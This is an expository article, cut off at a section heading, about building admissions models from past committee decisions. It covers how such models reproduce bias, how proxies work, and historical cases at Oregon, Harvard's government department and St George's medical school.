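# Training Admissions Models on Past Committee Decisions

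## How a model learns admissions from past decisions

In selective admissions, a university or training programme has more applicants than places and must choose among them. A committee usually makes the choice after reading each applicant's file. Since at least 1971, some institutions have also fitted statistical models to records of their committees' decisions. Such a model uses facts about an applicant to estimate how likely the committee would be to admit that person. The institution can then use the estimate to decide which files to read first, which to read quickly, and sometimes whom to reject without an interview.

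These models appeal to colleges mostly because reading applications is slow and the number of applications keeps growing. The Common Application, a form that US students fill in once and send to many colleges, carried 9.4 million first-year applications in the 2025–26 season, 5 percent more than the season before. That figure appears in a September 2026 letter from the House Committee on Education and Workforce to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The committee wanted to know how colleges use AI in admissions and how widespread the practice is, and relied largely on press reports. Those reports mostly concern help with paperwork and essays. Bloomberg Government's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) names Virginia Tech and the California Institute of Technology among the colleges involved, and colleges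 told Fortune (2025) that they do not rely on AI for the decision itself.

A model of the committee, a narrower and older tool, is fitted to predict what an admissions committee decided or how it scored applicants. Past decisions reflect both the committee's good judgement and its prejudices, and the data doesn't separate the two, so a model that predicts those decisions well will reproduce both on every file it processes. People who build these systems often treat a close match with past decisions as evidence that the system does what the institution wants. That inference is disputable, most obviously where the institution wants to be fairer than it used to be.

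### The file, the readers and the committee

Harvard College's admissions procedure is unusually well documented because a lawsuit over its treatment of Asian American applicants brought it into open court. In *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* (2020), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit described the procedure stage by stage and upheld Harvard's use of race. The Supreme Court ruled against Harvard in June 2023 (Hamid and Shah, 2023), so the description below covers the process before that ruling.

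For one entering class, Harvard received around 35,000 applications for about 1,600 places. Each file held test scores, school transcripts, activities and awards, facts about the applicant's parents, letters from teachers and a school counsellor, and essays. One admissions officer, the first reader, handled all the files from a given high school and gave each applicant six ratings: academic, extracurricular, athletic, school support, personal and overall. The best rating was 1. Readers did not use a formula for any of the ratings. The personal rating covered qualities such as courage, kindness and maturity, and a reader could base it on almost anything in the file.

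Ratings alone did not decide who was admitted. Harvard admitted 68.9 percent of applicants with an academic rating of 1, who made up 0.45 percent of the total. Regional subcommittees met for three to five days, and first readers argued for the applicants they favoured. The subcommittees then sent recommendations to a full committee of forty, which voted on applicants one at a time. This produced more than 2,000 tentative admissions, too many for the class. The committee cut some of them in what Harvard called the "lop", using a list that showed race, athletic rating, family income background and whether a parent had attended.

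The full committee often saw material that reached the file after the first reader rated it, such as a late interview report, so the ratings are not a complete record of what the voters knew. Whether an applicant survived the lop also depended on who else was in the pool that year. Both facts matter to anyone who wants to model the process.

Colleges call this style of selection holistic review, which means judging the whole application, including essays, letters and circumstances, without a fixed formula. Bastedo, Bowman and colleagues (2018), in *What are We Talking About When We Talk About Holistic Review?*, studied 311 admissions officers and found that they used three definitions of the term: whole file, whole person and whole context. "Whole file" officers read every part of the application. "Whole person" officers focus on what the applicant would bring to the college community. "Whole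 context" officers judge grades and scores against the opportunities that the applicant's family, school and neighbourhood offered. A student with good but not outstanding grades from a poor school could do well under the "whole context" definition and badly under the other two. If officers with different definitions sit on one committee, the archive still records only whether each applicant was admitted.

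Universities outside the United States also use holistic admissions. Bastedo (2025) reports in *Holistic Admissions* that South Korea, a country famous for its entrance examination, selected about a quarter of its students this way in 2019.

### From archive to ranking

To train a model on past decisions so that it can rank new applicants, the modeller first converts each application file into a row of numbers, the inputs, written *x*. In *Evaluating a Learned Admission-Prediction Model as a Replacement for Standardized Tests*, Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims (2023) did this for 13,248 undergraduate applications to a selective US institution, producing 1,434 columns. Of these, 171 were ordinary numbers and 888 were yes-or-no columns, each for one category, such as a particular intended major. The other 375 came from applicants' descriptions of their activities and honours, and measured how prominent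 a word or pair of words was in one application compared with the rest. The researchers did not have access to the transcripts, recommendation letters or college-specific essays that human readers had.

Choosing inputs takes judgement, and modellers sometimes ask the committee for guidance. *The Diverse Cohort Selection Problem* (2017) describes a classifier built from three years of one graduate programme's decisions. Its inputs included grades, test scores, research area, previous universities and features extracted from recommendation letters. The researchers chose one of those features, the length of the letter, after polling committee members on what they thought important. They also included the applicant's sex to see whether the classifier would pick up biased decisions.

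The label, *y*, is the answer that the model should learn to reproduce. Here it is the past decision, coded as 1 for admitted and 0 for not admitted. Coding the decisions involves choices. Lee and colleagues counted conditional offers as admissions and coded denied, wait-listed and withdrawn applicants as 0. An applicant the committee nearly admitted therefore has the same label as one it rejected immediately or one who withdrew.

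The modeller then looks for a rule that connects *x* to *y*. A common choice is logistic regression, which Waters and Miikkulainen, in *GRADE*, used to predict the decisions of the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin. It adds up the inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

$$P(y=1 \mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1x_1+\dots+b_kx_k)}}$$

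A computer searches for the weights *b* that make the recorded decisions as probable as possible. In symbols, with $p_i$ standing for the model's probability for past applicant *i*, it maximises

$$\sum_i \left[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\right]$$

This formula heavily penalizes a confident prediction that turns out wrong, but gives almost no penalty to one that turns out right. If an input has weight 0.7, raising it by one unit roughly doubles the odds of admission, because $e^{0.7}$ is about 2. Lee and colleagues used a more flexible method that learns from the same kind of label. It adds together many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left.

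Neither formula separates good reasons for admitting someone from bad ones. If the committee favoured applicants from certain schools, a weight on those schools makes the record more probable, so the search will find that weight. Random variation between readers largely averages out over thousands of files, but a consistent penalty on one kind of applicant does not.

Harvard's research office used this property as a diagnostic. According to the First Circuit, the office fitted logistic regressions to Harvard's past decisions and predicted the racial makeup of the admitted class better when race was an input. It also found that low-income applicants got an advantage, though a smaller one than athletes and the children of alumni. The office warned that its models left out many factors the committee had considered. This limits any such reading of the weights, because an included factor's weight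 also reflects omitted factors correlated with it.

To find out how well the rule works, the modeller tests it on files that were not used to fit it. Lee and colleagues held back a random 20 percent for this. The usual measure is agreement, often called accuracy, which is the share of cases in which the model gives the same answer as the past committee. When most applicants are rejected, a model can score high on agreement and still be bad at identifying the people who were admitted. The classifier in *The Diverse Cohort Selection Problem* agreed with the recorded decision for 85.5 percent of test applicants, but it identified only 42 percent of the people the programme had admitted, and only about a third of those it marked for admission had got in. These figures imply that the programme admitted roughly one test applicant in ten, so a rule that rejected everybody would have agreed with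 about 90 percent of the decisions.

When a model identifies few of the admitted applicants, its inputs may be missing something. *Comment on "Rubric-based holistic review represents a change from traditional graduate admissions approaches in physics"* (2023) argues this about a physics programme in Michigan. Faculty there scored applicants under a long list of fixed headings, but even a model with all of those scores predicted the decisions poorly. The *Comment* takes this as a strong sign that considerations outside the official list influenced the committee. It cites earlier regressions in which women and applicants from under-represented minorities had better chances than others with the same grades and physics test scores. The inference is reasonable but not certain, since a committee that applied the headings inconsistently would also be hard to predict.

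The last step is to run the model on new applicants, sort them by predicted probability and set a cutoff. The cutoff can be a fixed probability, or it can depend on the number of places available. Several cutoffs can also divide applicants into groups for different treatment. Lee and colleagues proposed ten pools of equal size, with human readers still reading every file. Student Select, a company that sells admissions software, sorts applicants into three tiers by their likelihood of admission, its chief technology officer told Higher Ed Dive. Admissions officers can approve those in the top tier more quickly, and college staff still review the rest.

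Sorting treats each applicant as a separate case, although the committee was assembling a class. Lee and colleagues give the example of a college that has admitted one cellist and may then be less likely to admit the next, because its orchestra needs other instruments. A model fitted to individual files cannot represent this, so it would give two equally good cellists the same high score and place both above the admission cutoff.

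### Three things a model could predict

All of this treats the past decision as the prediction target, mainly because that is what the archive contains. An institution might have at least two other targets in mind, and these are often closer to what it cares about.

The committee's decision is the easiest training label to obtain. Every applicant has one, including those who were rejected, and it reflects whatever the readers saw in the letters and essays. A model trained on it predicts only whether the committee would have admitted an applicant. If the committee undervalued some applicants, a model that predicts its decisions perfectly will undervalue them too.

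An institution could instead train a model to predict students' later results, such as their grades or whether they finished. These look more objective, but the institution has them only for students it admitted, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Tang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) gives the example of a music school whose committee can consult the later transcripts of violinists it admitted but has none for those it turned away. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, raised the same objection to Higher Ed Dive and added that the gap makes it impossible to check whether admissions software works. The institution must also choose which result to predict. Benjamin Lira Luttges, a psychologist who studies AI in admissions, told the same publication that it is not clear society knows what it wants admissions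 to maximise. First-year grades do not measure whether a college has admitted future teachers or the players it needs for a working orchestra.

The remaining target is what the institution would decide on reflection, if it had time to reread the file and applied its present rules. This is probably what most people mean when they say they want a model to share a committee's values. No archive contains these decisions, and Harvard's personal rating shows how far the record can drift from them. Until 2018, Harvard's written instructions did not say whether readers should consider race in assigning that rating. After the lawsuit began, Harvard told them not to. Harvard maintained that race had never played a part in the rating, but a modeller who pooled the years would still mix scores given under different instructions. Bloem, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and Practice in U.S. College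 Admissions*, note that many colleges have revisited their admissions practices in recent years. Bastedo reports that South Korea's education ministry has removed essays, recommendations and outside awards from holistic admissions step by step. An older Korean archive therefore records judgements of evidence that readers may no longer see.

A rejected applicant can have a different label under each target. Suppose a tired reader passed over a strong file. The past decision is 0, and there are no later grades. The decision on reflection might well be 1, but somebody would have to reread the file to find out, and the model was supposed to spare people from rereading thousands of files. Relabelling old files in this way could improve the treatment of this year's applicants, but it would not help the person who was passed over. Tang and colleagues therefore separate the two aims, calling the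 repair of past wrongs corrective and the sharing out of current places distributive.

So the choice of target comes before any choice of method. A report from the advocacy group Student Defense, which Sanchez (2026) covered in *Student Protections Haven't Kept Up With Higher Ed's Adoption of AI*, similarly advises college leaders to ask what problem an AI product is meant to solve before they adopt it.

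### An example with two schools

Suppose an institution trains a model on past decisions but suspects that its committee was unfair to one group. The obvious remedy is to delete the column that records group membership. A small invented example shows what can happen as a result.

Groups A and B each have 500 applicants, of whom 200 are strong, and the files clearly show which ones. The committee admitted 80 strong applicants from A, 48 from B, and nobody else. The selection rate, the share of a group's applicants who get in, was 80/500 or 16 percent for A and 48/500 or 9.6 percent for B. Since the groups are equally strong, the difference is systematic bias, a consistent penalty that the selection criteria do not justify. The committee admitted 40 percent of the strong applicants in A and 24 percent of those in B, a gap of 16 percentage points.

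Applicants come from two types of school. Type X has 80 percent of the strong applicants from A and 20 percent of those from B, and type Y has the rest. The committee did not care about schools. Within each group it admitted the same share of strong applicants from X as from Y, which gives the following counts (fractions are averages):

| School type | Strong A | Strong B | Admitted A | Admitted B | Admitted share of all strong |
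|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 160 | 40 | 64 | 9.6 | 73.6 / 200 = 0.368 |
| Y | 40 | 160 | 16 | 38.4 | 54.4 / 200 = 0.272 |
| Both | 200 | 200 | 80 | 48 | 128 / 400 = 0.320 |

Suppose a logistic regression has applicant strength and school type as inputs, but not group. It predicts a probability of nearly zero for weak applicants, because the committee never admitted one. For strong applicants, its best fit is the average admission rate at each type of school, which is 0.368 at X and 0.272 at Y. The model therefore puts a weight of about 0.44 on attending a type X school, even though the committee gave school type no weight. School type has become a proxy for group, which means it is a permitted input that carries information about a trait left out of the inputs.

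After the deletion, the average prediction for a strong applicant from A is 0.8 × 0.368 + 0.2 × 0.272, or about 0.349. For one from B it is 0.2 × 0.368 + 0.8 × 0.272, or about 0.291. The gap has shrunk from 0.16 to about 0.06, so an auditor who looked only at averages would probably consider the deletion a success.

But the institution has 128 places to fill, and it fills them from the top of the list. All 200 strong applicants at X score 0.368, higher than anyone at Y, so every place goes to X. If the institution breaks the ties by lot, it admits 128 of those 200 people. Since 80 percent of them belong to A, it admits about 102 people from A and 26 from B, whereas the committee admitted 80 and 48. The selection rate rises from 16 percent to about 20.5 percent for A and falls from 9.6 percent to about 5.1 percent for B. Strong applicants at Y, most of them from B, now have no chance of admission.

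Deleting the sensitive column can therefore leave the selected group more unequal than the committee left it. If the model had kept the column, strong applicants from A would have scored 0.40 and those from B 0.24, and all 128 places would have gone to A. The inequality comes from the cut-off, which can admit everyone in one group and no one in another even when their scores differ only modestly. Suppose the institution had kept the model without the column but run a lottery, giving each strong applicant a chance of admission equal to the predicted score. On average, it would have admitted about 70 people from A and 58 from B, which is fairer than the committee's own result and uses the same predictions.

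Finocchiaro, Maio and colleagues (2021) argue in *Bridging Machine Learning and Mechanism Design towards Algorithmic Fairness* that predicting something about people and allocating scarce resources among them are separate operations, and that studying either one alone can miss disparities between groups. How much the cut-off matters also depends on how scarce the places are. With 400 places in the example, every strong applicant would get in, and the 0.44 on school type would not change anyone's result.

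Real archives have hundreds of possible proxies and no clean division into strong and weak, so the effect is harder to predict than in the example. Lee and colleagues tested it on their data by removing race, sex, family income, parents' education, citizenship, region and several related columns. In the group that their model ranked highest, a little over half of the test applicants, the share from under-represented minorities fell from 22.9 to 14.6 percent and the share of women from 40.0 to 31.5 percent. Unlike the committee in the invented case, this one had admitted both groups at higher rates than other applicants. Under-represented minorities made up 14.6 percent of the test applicants and 26.9 percent of those admitted. Removing the columns removed part of that pattern, just as it would have removed part of a penalty. The share of alumni's children, whose status was not among the deleted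 columns, stayed at 5.0 percent.

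## Two departments that modelled their own committees: Oregon in 1971 and Harvard in 1993

The models described so far were meant to reproduce the committee's decisions, whether or not the committee chose well. Two departments also checked their committees' choices against how admitted students did later. At the University of Oregon, the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who sat on his department's admissions committee, found that simple formulas predicted students' later standing better than the committee did. Two decades later, the chair of a Harvard committee and two colleagues suspected a similar weakness in their own department but found the opposite.

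### Replacing a judge with a formula

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, traced the idea of modelling a judge to Henry Wallace, later vice-president of the United States. Wallace proposed in 1923 that linear models could show what was on a corn judge's mind. Hoffman (1960) turned the idea into a method for psychologists in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*. Hoffman gave each judge a stack of profiles, each containing the same kinds of scores, and recorded the judgements. Hoffman then used linear regression to find the weighted sum of the scores that best reproduced those judgements.

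Two of Hoffman's judges estimated the intelligence of 100 people from nine scores each. The formula's output correlated .95 with one judge's estimates and .83 with the other's. (A correlation of 0 means two sets of numbers have no straight-line relationship, and 1 means they line up perfectly.) Another judge, a psychologist rating sociability, described an elaborate procedure in which some scores mattered mainly at the extremes and others were considered in pairs. Hoffman built those rules into a formula, but its output correlated slightly less with the psychologist's ratings (.88) than a plain weighted sum did (.91).

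Even so, the psychologist may not have been adding up weighted scores. Hoffman pointed out that $X+Y$ and $\sqrt{X^2+Y^2+2XY}$ give the same answer for positive scores, so nobody could tell from a record of judgements which one a judge was using. The term "paramorphic representation" borrows from mineralogy, where calcite is called a paramorph of aragonite because both are calcium carbonate but have different crystal structures. Hoffman's formula can predict a judge's decisions well without showing how the judge reached them, in roughly the way that a chemical formula gives a crystal's composition but not its structure.

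In *A Circuitous Route to Bootstrapping Selection Procedures*, Rorer programmed a computer to act as 11 judges and showed that a model can fit a judge's decisions well without capturing how the judge made them. One simulated judge rated applicants by their lowest score, another counted their high scores, and another multiplied two scores. A weighted sum of the scores correlated .88 even with the judgements produced by multiplying. It did less well with judges that considered the scores one at a time and stopped at the first clear signal.

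Dawes used the word "bootstrapping" for the next step, replacing the judge with the formula. (Statisticians also use the word for an unrelated resampling method.) An institution fits a linear model to its experts' judgements, then ranks new cases by the model's output instead of asking the experts. In nearly every study Dawes reviewed, the model predicted outcomes better than the experts did, even though it was an imperfect copy of them and all its weights came from their judgements. For instance, psychology students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' first-year grades from ten facts about each. Dawes reports that linear models of these judges were more accurate than the judges in every case.

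### The 111 students

The Oregon study covered 111 psychology graduate students the department admitted between 1964 and 1967, excluding those who had dropped out for non-academic reasons. In spring 1969, faculty members rated the students they felt comfortable rating, on a scale from 5 (outstanding) to 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty). Students had an average of 5.67 raters each. Dawes defended the use of faculty opinion by arguing that it largely determined what job, if any, a student got afterwards.

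The formulas used three facts from the application: the score on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE, a standardised test), undergraduate grades, and a six-point index of how selective the undergraduate college was. The committee members had the whole file. These are the correlations with the later faculty ratings:

| Predictor | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Committee's average rating of the applicant | .19 |
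| Linear model of the committee | .25 |
| Random weights with the correct signs, average of 10,000 models | .39 |
| Equal weights | .48 |
| Regression on the faculty ratings, tested on students not used to fit it | .38 |

The regression in the last row was trained on the later ratings, so it is not a model of the committee. Alpha Architect's *A case study of graduate admissions* (2013), an investment firm's summary of Dawes's 1971 paper, adds that undergraduate grades alone correlated .21 with those ratings. Grades alone therefore predicted the ratings about as well as the committee did.

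The committee's correlation of .19 is based on only 23 of the 111 students, because the committee had changed its rating scale slightly from year to year. With so small a sample, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −.24 to .56, which includes every other figure in the table. The result is therefore weak evidence that this committee was worse than its model. The evidence for bootstrapping in general is much stronger, since it comes from many judges in several studies.

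### Policy, bias and noise

Dawes's explanation in 1971 was that people follow sensible principles inconsistently. An admissions reader may weigh aptitude and past work correctly but still be affected by tiredness, a headache or a run of unusually strong earlier files. A model fitted to many of the reader's judgements applies the same principles consistently.

To see what else it keeps, write the committee's score for applicant *i* as a sum of three parts:

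$$J_i = P(x_i) + B(x_i) + e_i$$

*P* is the policy, meaning the score the applicant would get if the committee applied its justified criteria consistently. *B* is systematic bias, and *e* is noise, which averages out to zero over applicants with the same file *x*. Linear regression looks for the model *m* with the smallest average squared error. For applicants with the same *x*, that error is

$$E\left[(J-m)^2 \mid x\right] = \left(P(x)+B(x)-m(x)\right)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(e \mid x)$$

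Noise appears only in the last term, which does not depend on the model. The other term is smallest when $m(x)=P(x)+B(x)$, so with enough files and a flexible enough formula, the fitted model approaches policy plus bias.

Suppose a committee scores applicants out of 100, takes 3 points off anyone from an unfamiliar college, and has random noise in its scores with a standard deviation of 10 points. If two applicants are equally good and one comes from an unfamiliar college, that applicant still gets the higher score about 42 percent of the time because of the noise. A model fitted to 500 files of each kind would estimate the penalty with a standard error of about 0.6 points, so it would almost certainly detect it. The model would then rank the applicant from the unfamiliar college lower every time, because it applies the penalty without the noise.

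According to Dawes's explanation, the model extracts valid principles provided that the judge's departures from them "are not systematically related to the variables the decision maker is considering" (quoted in Dawes, 1972, *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*). A consistent penalty on applicants from certain colleges breaks that condition.

Rorer's simulation shows the effect of removing noise alone. The computer judged the same cases twice, with enough random error added that the two sets of judgements correlated only .60. Rorer fitted models to one set and used them to predict the other. Nearly all the linear models predicted the second set better than the judgements they were fitted to did. When two equally noisy copies of a policy correlate .60 with each other, the policy itself correlates $\sqrt{.60}$, or about .77, with either copy, and a model that comes close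 to the policy gets most of that gain. Rorer wrote that the model in effect works out what the judge is trying to do and then does it with perfect reliability. That description fits the simulation because the computer's instructions contained no bias for the model to copy.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, instead divide a judgement into a random part, a part that a linear formula can reproduce, and a consistent remainder that might reflect intuition about unusual combinations. They report that studies consistently find that only the linear part is related to outcomes. This is good evidence against relying on a judge's intuition, but it doesn't show that the linear part is fair, since that part would include the invented committee's entire 3-point penalty.

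### Random weights

By 1972 Dawes had withdrawn the 1971 explanation with the words "I was wrong." The mistake was to compare the model only with the committee. The model could beat the committee without capturing its wisdom, simply by being perfectly consistent, as any formula is. A fair test would also compare the model with formulas that aren't based on the committee's decisions.

Dawes asked a research assistant to build formulas with random weights. The inputs were first put on a standard scale, with higher values expected to mean better performance. For each input, the assistant drew a random number from a normal distribution, dropped any minus sign, and used the result as the weight. Repeating this 10,000 times for each prediction problem produced the random models in the table. They averaged .39 at Oregon, compared with .25 for the model of the committee.

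Across the five problems that Dawes compared, the random models beat the models of the judges in three and lost in two, one of them by only .31 to .30. Dawes concluded in 1972 that random weights were better on average, but by 1979 he made the more careful claim that they did about as well. Either claim undercuts the idea that bootstrapping distils expertise. The experts chose the inputs and knew whether a higher or lower value of each was better. Beyond that, their view of how much each input should count added little or nothing. Dawes was reluctant to give up the idea, which he called beautiful and Pythagorean in the 1972 talk.

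Equal weights did better still, and there is a proof that they must beat the average random model. Suppose there are *M* standardised inputs, where input *i* has a positive correlation $r_i$ with the outcome and the average correlation between inputs is $\bar r$. The equally weighted sum correlates with the outcome at

$$\frac{\sum r_i}{\sqrt{M+M(M-1)\bar r}}$$

Since $\bar r$ can't exceed 1, the denominator can't exceed *M*, so the result is at least the average of the $r_i$. The same argument works with the random models in place of the inputs, because averaging thousands of them gives equal weights. Equal weights also beat the regression at Oregon, because a regression fitted to a few dozen students gives unstable weights. According to Dawes, fitted weights need 15 or 20 observations per input to do better than equal ones.

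Weights matter so little because different weighted sums tend to rank people similarly. If *X* and *Y* are uncorrelated, $X+2Y$ and $2X+Y$ correlate .80, even though their weights are reversed. If *X* and *Y* correlate .5, as test scores and grades might, the two sums correlate .93. Accuracy therefore hardly changes near the best weights, a pattern for which Dawes borrowed the term "flat maximum."

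The Oregon figures vary quite a bit, though, from .25 to .48. A likely reason is that everyone in the sample had already been admitted. Dawes noted elsewhere in the 1979 article that selection can produce negative correlations between predictors. An applicant with poor test scores usually needed good grades to get in, so low scores tend to go with high grades among admitted students. If *X* and *Y* correlate −.5, the two sums above correlate only .50, and the choice of weights matters a good deal. The spread at Oregon may therefore reflect the admitted students more than the applicants a model would have to rank.

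Two formulas can predict equally well and still admit different people. If a programme admits the top tenth of its applicants, two formulas whose scores correlate .80 will agree on only a little over half of the names, assuming that the scores follow a bell curve. A committee's weights can therefore affect who is admitted without improving the prediction of success. This should concern anyone who defends a model of the committee because it predicts well, since other weights could have given the institution the same accuracy and perhaps spread the places more fairly.

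### What Oregon did with its formula

Dawes found that the committee had admitted nobody who scored below a certain point on the model of its decisions. According to Dawes and colleagues, a cut-off there would have removed 55 percent of the applicants whom the committee considered and rejected. Dawes told the other members that the following year they would see only applicants who had passed the cut-off, but he slipped in the file of any applicant below it who seemed to have some strength that grades and test scores didn't reflect. No colleague noticed, and none of these applicants got a rating high enough to have any chance of a place.

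The deception made for quite a good test of whether the committee agreed with the screen, since colleagues who believed that every file had passed it had no reason to mark these ones down. It showed that the committee would have rejected these applicants anyway, but not whether they would have made good psychologists. Dawes and colleagues argue that for every applicant below the line with a special strength, there was one above it with a comparable strength, so passing over the lower-scoring applicant was fair, but this defence depends on the score itself being fair.

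Rorer reported Dawes's estimate that applying the same cut-off across American graduate schools would save $18 million a year, assuming committees spent ten minutes on each file. By 1979 Dawes knew of four universities that used a linear model in selecting applicants: Illinois, New York University, Oregon and the University of California, Santa Barbara. All four used it only for screening, and people chose among the applicants who passed.

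Dawes had heard most of the objections by then. A dean remarked that the formula's correlation of about .4 was no improvement on the committee's .2, because "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes answered that squaring the correlations gives the share of variation each accounts for, 16 percent against 4, and that nobody had shown the remaining 84 percent to be predictable by any method. He also overheard a young woman at a fair complain that it was horribly unfair for a psychology department to reject her on numbers alone, without an interview. Dawes thought the department would have learned no more from an interview, and that grades from three and a half years of work were a fairer basis than ten minutes with a folder. His reply is a strong argument against interviews, which can easily add noise, but it is weaker where the numbers consistently put some applicants at a disadvantage, as they may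 if good colleges were closed to them.

### Harvard's government department

*The Science of Political Science Graduate Admissions*, by King, Bruce and Gilligan, begins with Dawes's claim that no study had shown human judgement to beat a statistical formula using the same coded information. Gary King chaired the admissions committee of Harvard's Department of Government, which received 600 to 700 applications a year for its doctoral programme and admitted 40 to 50 people. Until then the committee had decided almost everything by reading and discussion. King and his colleagues suspected that the committee was wasting the information in grades and test scores.

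Two faculty members read each file and scored it from 1 to 14, with no definition of what any score meant. The committee discarded weaker applications in stages until about 100 were left, and nearly all of its six or so members read those. The committee then met for a day and cut the list to about 45, partly based on the balance between fields such as American politics and political theory.

To see what the scores reflected, King and colleagues coded six facts from the files of one entering class: overall grades, grades in the main subject, the quantitative GRE score, two summaries of recommenders' ratings on a form, and a ranking of the undergraduate college. All six helped predict the committee's scores, and the pattern held for a second class, so the committee was not scoring at random.

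They then predicted the grades that students earned at Harvard. The committee's score was a very good predictor, and once the regression included it, the coded facts did not improve the prediction. The readers had evidently taken into account all the useful information in the grades and test scores, and had also found something useful in the essays and letters, which nobody had coded.

Including the committee's score also helped with the selective labels problem. The better a committee chooses, the less test scores will seem to matter among the people it admits, because those admitted with weak scores usually have some other strength. Statisticians often correct for this by estimating each person's chance of admission, which requires strong assumptions. King and colleagues used the committee's score in place of that estimate. The correction is incomplete because the final decisions also depended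 on the applicant's field and on the discussion at the meeting.

### Using the model to assign readers

Since the formula could not improve on the committee's choices, the department used it to save time. King and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to four years of decisions, with more than 600 applicants in each year. To label applicants as admitted or not, they used the committee's ranking and ignored what the university did afterwards, because Harvard sometimes passed over a borderline applicant who needed money in favour of a lower-ranked one who could pay. This kept that preference out of the training data.

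The model predicted the committee's decisions only roughly. Admitted applicants had higher predicted probabilities on average, but very few applicants scored above .5, some with very low probabilities got in, and some with high ones did not. King and colleagues therefore rejected any automatic cut-off. They treated admissions as a search and assigned more readers where good candidates were more likely to be found. The GRADE system at Texas later used a similar idea.

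Under the new rules one member of the faculty read every file, where previously two had. An applicant got a second reading in any of these cases:

- the reader gave the file a high score;
- the model predicted a high probability of admission;
- the reader disliked the application but pressed a button asking for a colleague to look at it.

A low prediction alone could not reject an applicant, and a high one could protect an applicant from an unsympathetic reader. But applicants the model rated poorly now had one reader instead of two, and if that reader was tired and didn't press the button, nothing else would bring the file back. Any consistent bias in the model would therefore affect who was protected against a bad reading.

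The department also reduced the noise in the readings. Readers had been writing their scores on a sheet attached to the file, where the next reader could see them. A new computer program hid everyone's scores until the scoring was over. It also replaced the 14-point scale with one from 0 to 100 and attached a description to most of the steps, so that 50 meant marginal and 70 meant probably admit. Readers' later scores had about the same average and spread, with a few exceptions. Harvard kept its readers and made them more consistent, instead of using a formula to deal with inconsistency as Oregon had.

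### Minority applicants

Before the changes, files from African American, Puerto Rican, Chicano and Native American applicants carried a bright green sticker on the outside and a pink sheet inside. King and colleagues had the sticker and sheet removed, and their program did not show readers an applicant's minority status until scoring was complete. They asked readers to judge on merit and to ignore race, gender and field where possible. A careful reader could often still work out an applicant's background from the file.

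Hiding the sticker changes the scores that people give, and so the labels for any later model, whereas deleting a column changes only a model's inputs. King and colleagues, by contrast, kept an indicator for minority status in their model because the committee applied a different standard to those applicants. After some minority applicants won places on the main list, the committee reread the files of the remaining minority applicants. By departmental custom, it admitted any of them it believed would complete the programme, on a separate affirmative action list. If the committee had applied that standard to all applicants, it would have admitted 200 to 300 people a year. A model without the indicator would have combined the two standards into one that the committee never used.

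### Why the two results differ

The findings conflict. If coded facts add nothing to the committee's score at Harvard, then no weighted sum of those facts can predict better than the score. At Oregon, however, even sums with random weights appeared to predict better than the committee's score.

Part of the explanation may be that Harvard's committee was better. Nearly all its members read the files of the strongest applicants, and the study averaged their scores, which removes much of the noise that a model would otherwise remove. But Oregon's figure was also an average, and chance could account for much of the gap. The Oregon committee's .19 comes from 23 students. Harvard admitted 40 to 50 applicants a year and about 70 percent enrolled, so each entering class had roughly 30 students with grades. With groups that small, a useful contribution from test scores could easily go undetected,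 so it is safer to read "adds nothing" as "adds nothing large".

The two studies also used different outcomes, and neither was ideal. King and colleagues would have liked to follow students to their degrees and first jobs, but Harvard destroyed most application files after four years, so course grades were the only measure of success they could compute. Graduate grades are high and vary little. They may also reflect the same qualities that impress an admissions committee, because the same kind of people make both judgements. This problem is worse for Oregon's ratings, which were the department's own opinion of its students. If the faculty undervalued some group, the committee's bias against that group would have looked like good judgement.

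Neither study could identify good applicants whom the committee had turned away. King and colleagues mention that their department had rejected many people who became eminent political scientists, including several of its own professors. They suggest that a better study would admit some borderline applicants at random, to show how such applicants do when the committee hasn't picked them.

Oregon and Harvard also differed in what they told the public. Oregon eventually gave applicants its screening formula, the minimum score and the chance of admission at each level above it. Harvard withheld its coefficients to protect confidentiality and stop applicants from calculating their chances. King and colleagues suspected that one of their inputs, the ranking of undergraduate colleges, was somewhat biased against large, high-quality state universities such as Michigan. Without the coefficients,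 an outsider can't tell how much that ranking counted. Rorer had argued that turning an admissions policy into a formula opens it to question and makes it easier to change, but at Harvard only people with access to the formula could question it.

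## St George's Hospital Medical School, 1979 to 1988

Oregon used its formula to remove the weakest applicants, and Harvard used one to decide how many people read each file. By 1982, St George's Hospital Medical School in London was using a computer program to make the whole first selection, which decided who got an interview. The program marked applicants down for being female or having a non-European name. In 1988 the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced Britain's race discrimination law, found that the school had broken that law.

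### Copying the panel

St George's received about 12 applications for each of its 150 places. It interviewed about a quarter of the applicants and made offers to roughly 70 percent of those, so most rejections were based on the written application alone. These figures come from *A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the British Medical Journal (BMJ) by Lowry and Macpherson (1988).

Geoffrey Franglen, the school's vice-dean, was one of the assessors who read the forms. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he began writing the program in the 1970s, mainly to save time but also to remove inconsistencies between assessors. He watched the selectors' decisions over several years and adjusted the program to match them, using academic results and every other criterion they seemed to consider relevant. In 1979 the program and the assessors both graded that year's applicants. Lowry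 and Macpherson report a 90 to 95 percent correlation between the program's grades and the panel's, and the school's administrators took this as proof that the program could replace the panel.

IEEE Spectrum describes the same result as agreement in 90 to 95 percent of cases. Correlation and agreement are different measures, but they give similar numbers here. If gradings follow a bell curve and the top quarter of applicants get interviews, a correlation of .90 to .95 means the program and the panel make the same decision on about 89 to 92 percent of applicants. Rejecting everybody would have matched the panel on 75 percent. With 2,000 applicants and 500 interviews, the program would have passed over roughly 80 to 115 people the panel would have invited, and invited the same number of others. Some of those differences presumably came from noise in the panel's gradings, which Franglen wanted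 to remove, but the correlation doesn't show how many.

### Points for sex and origin

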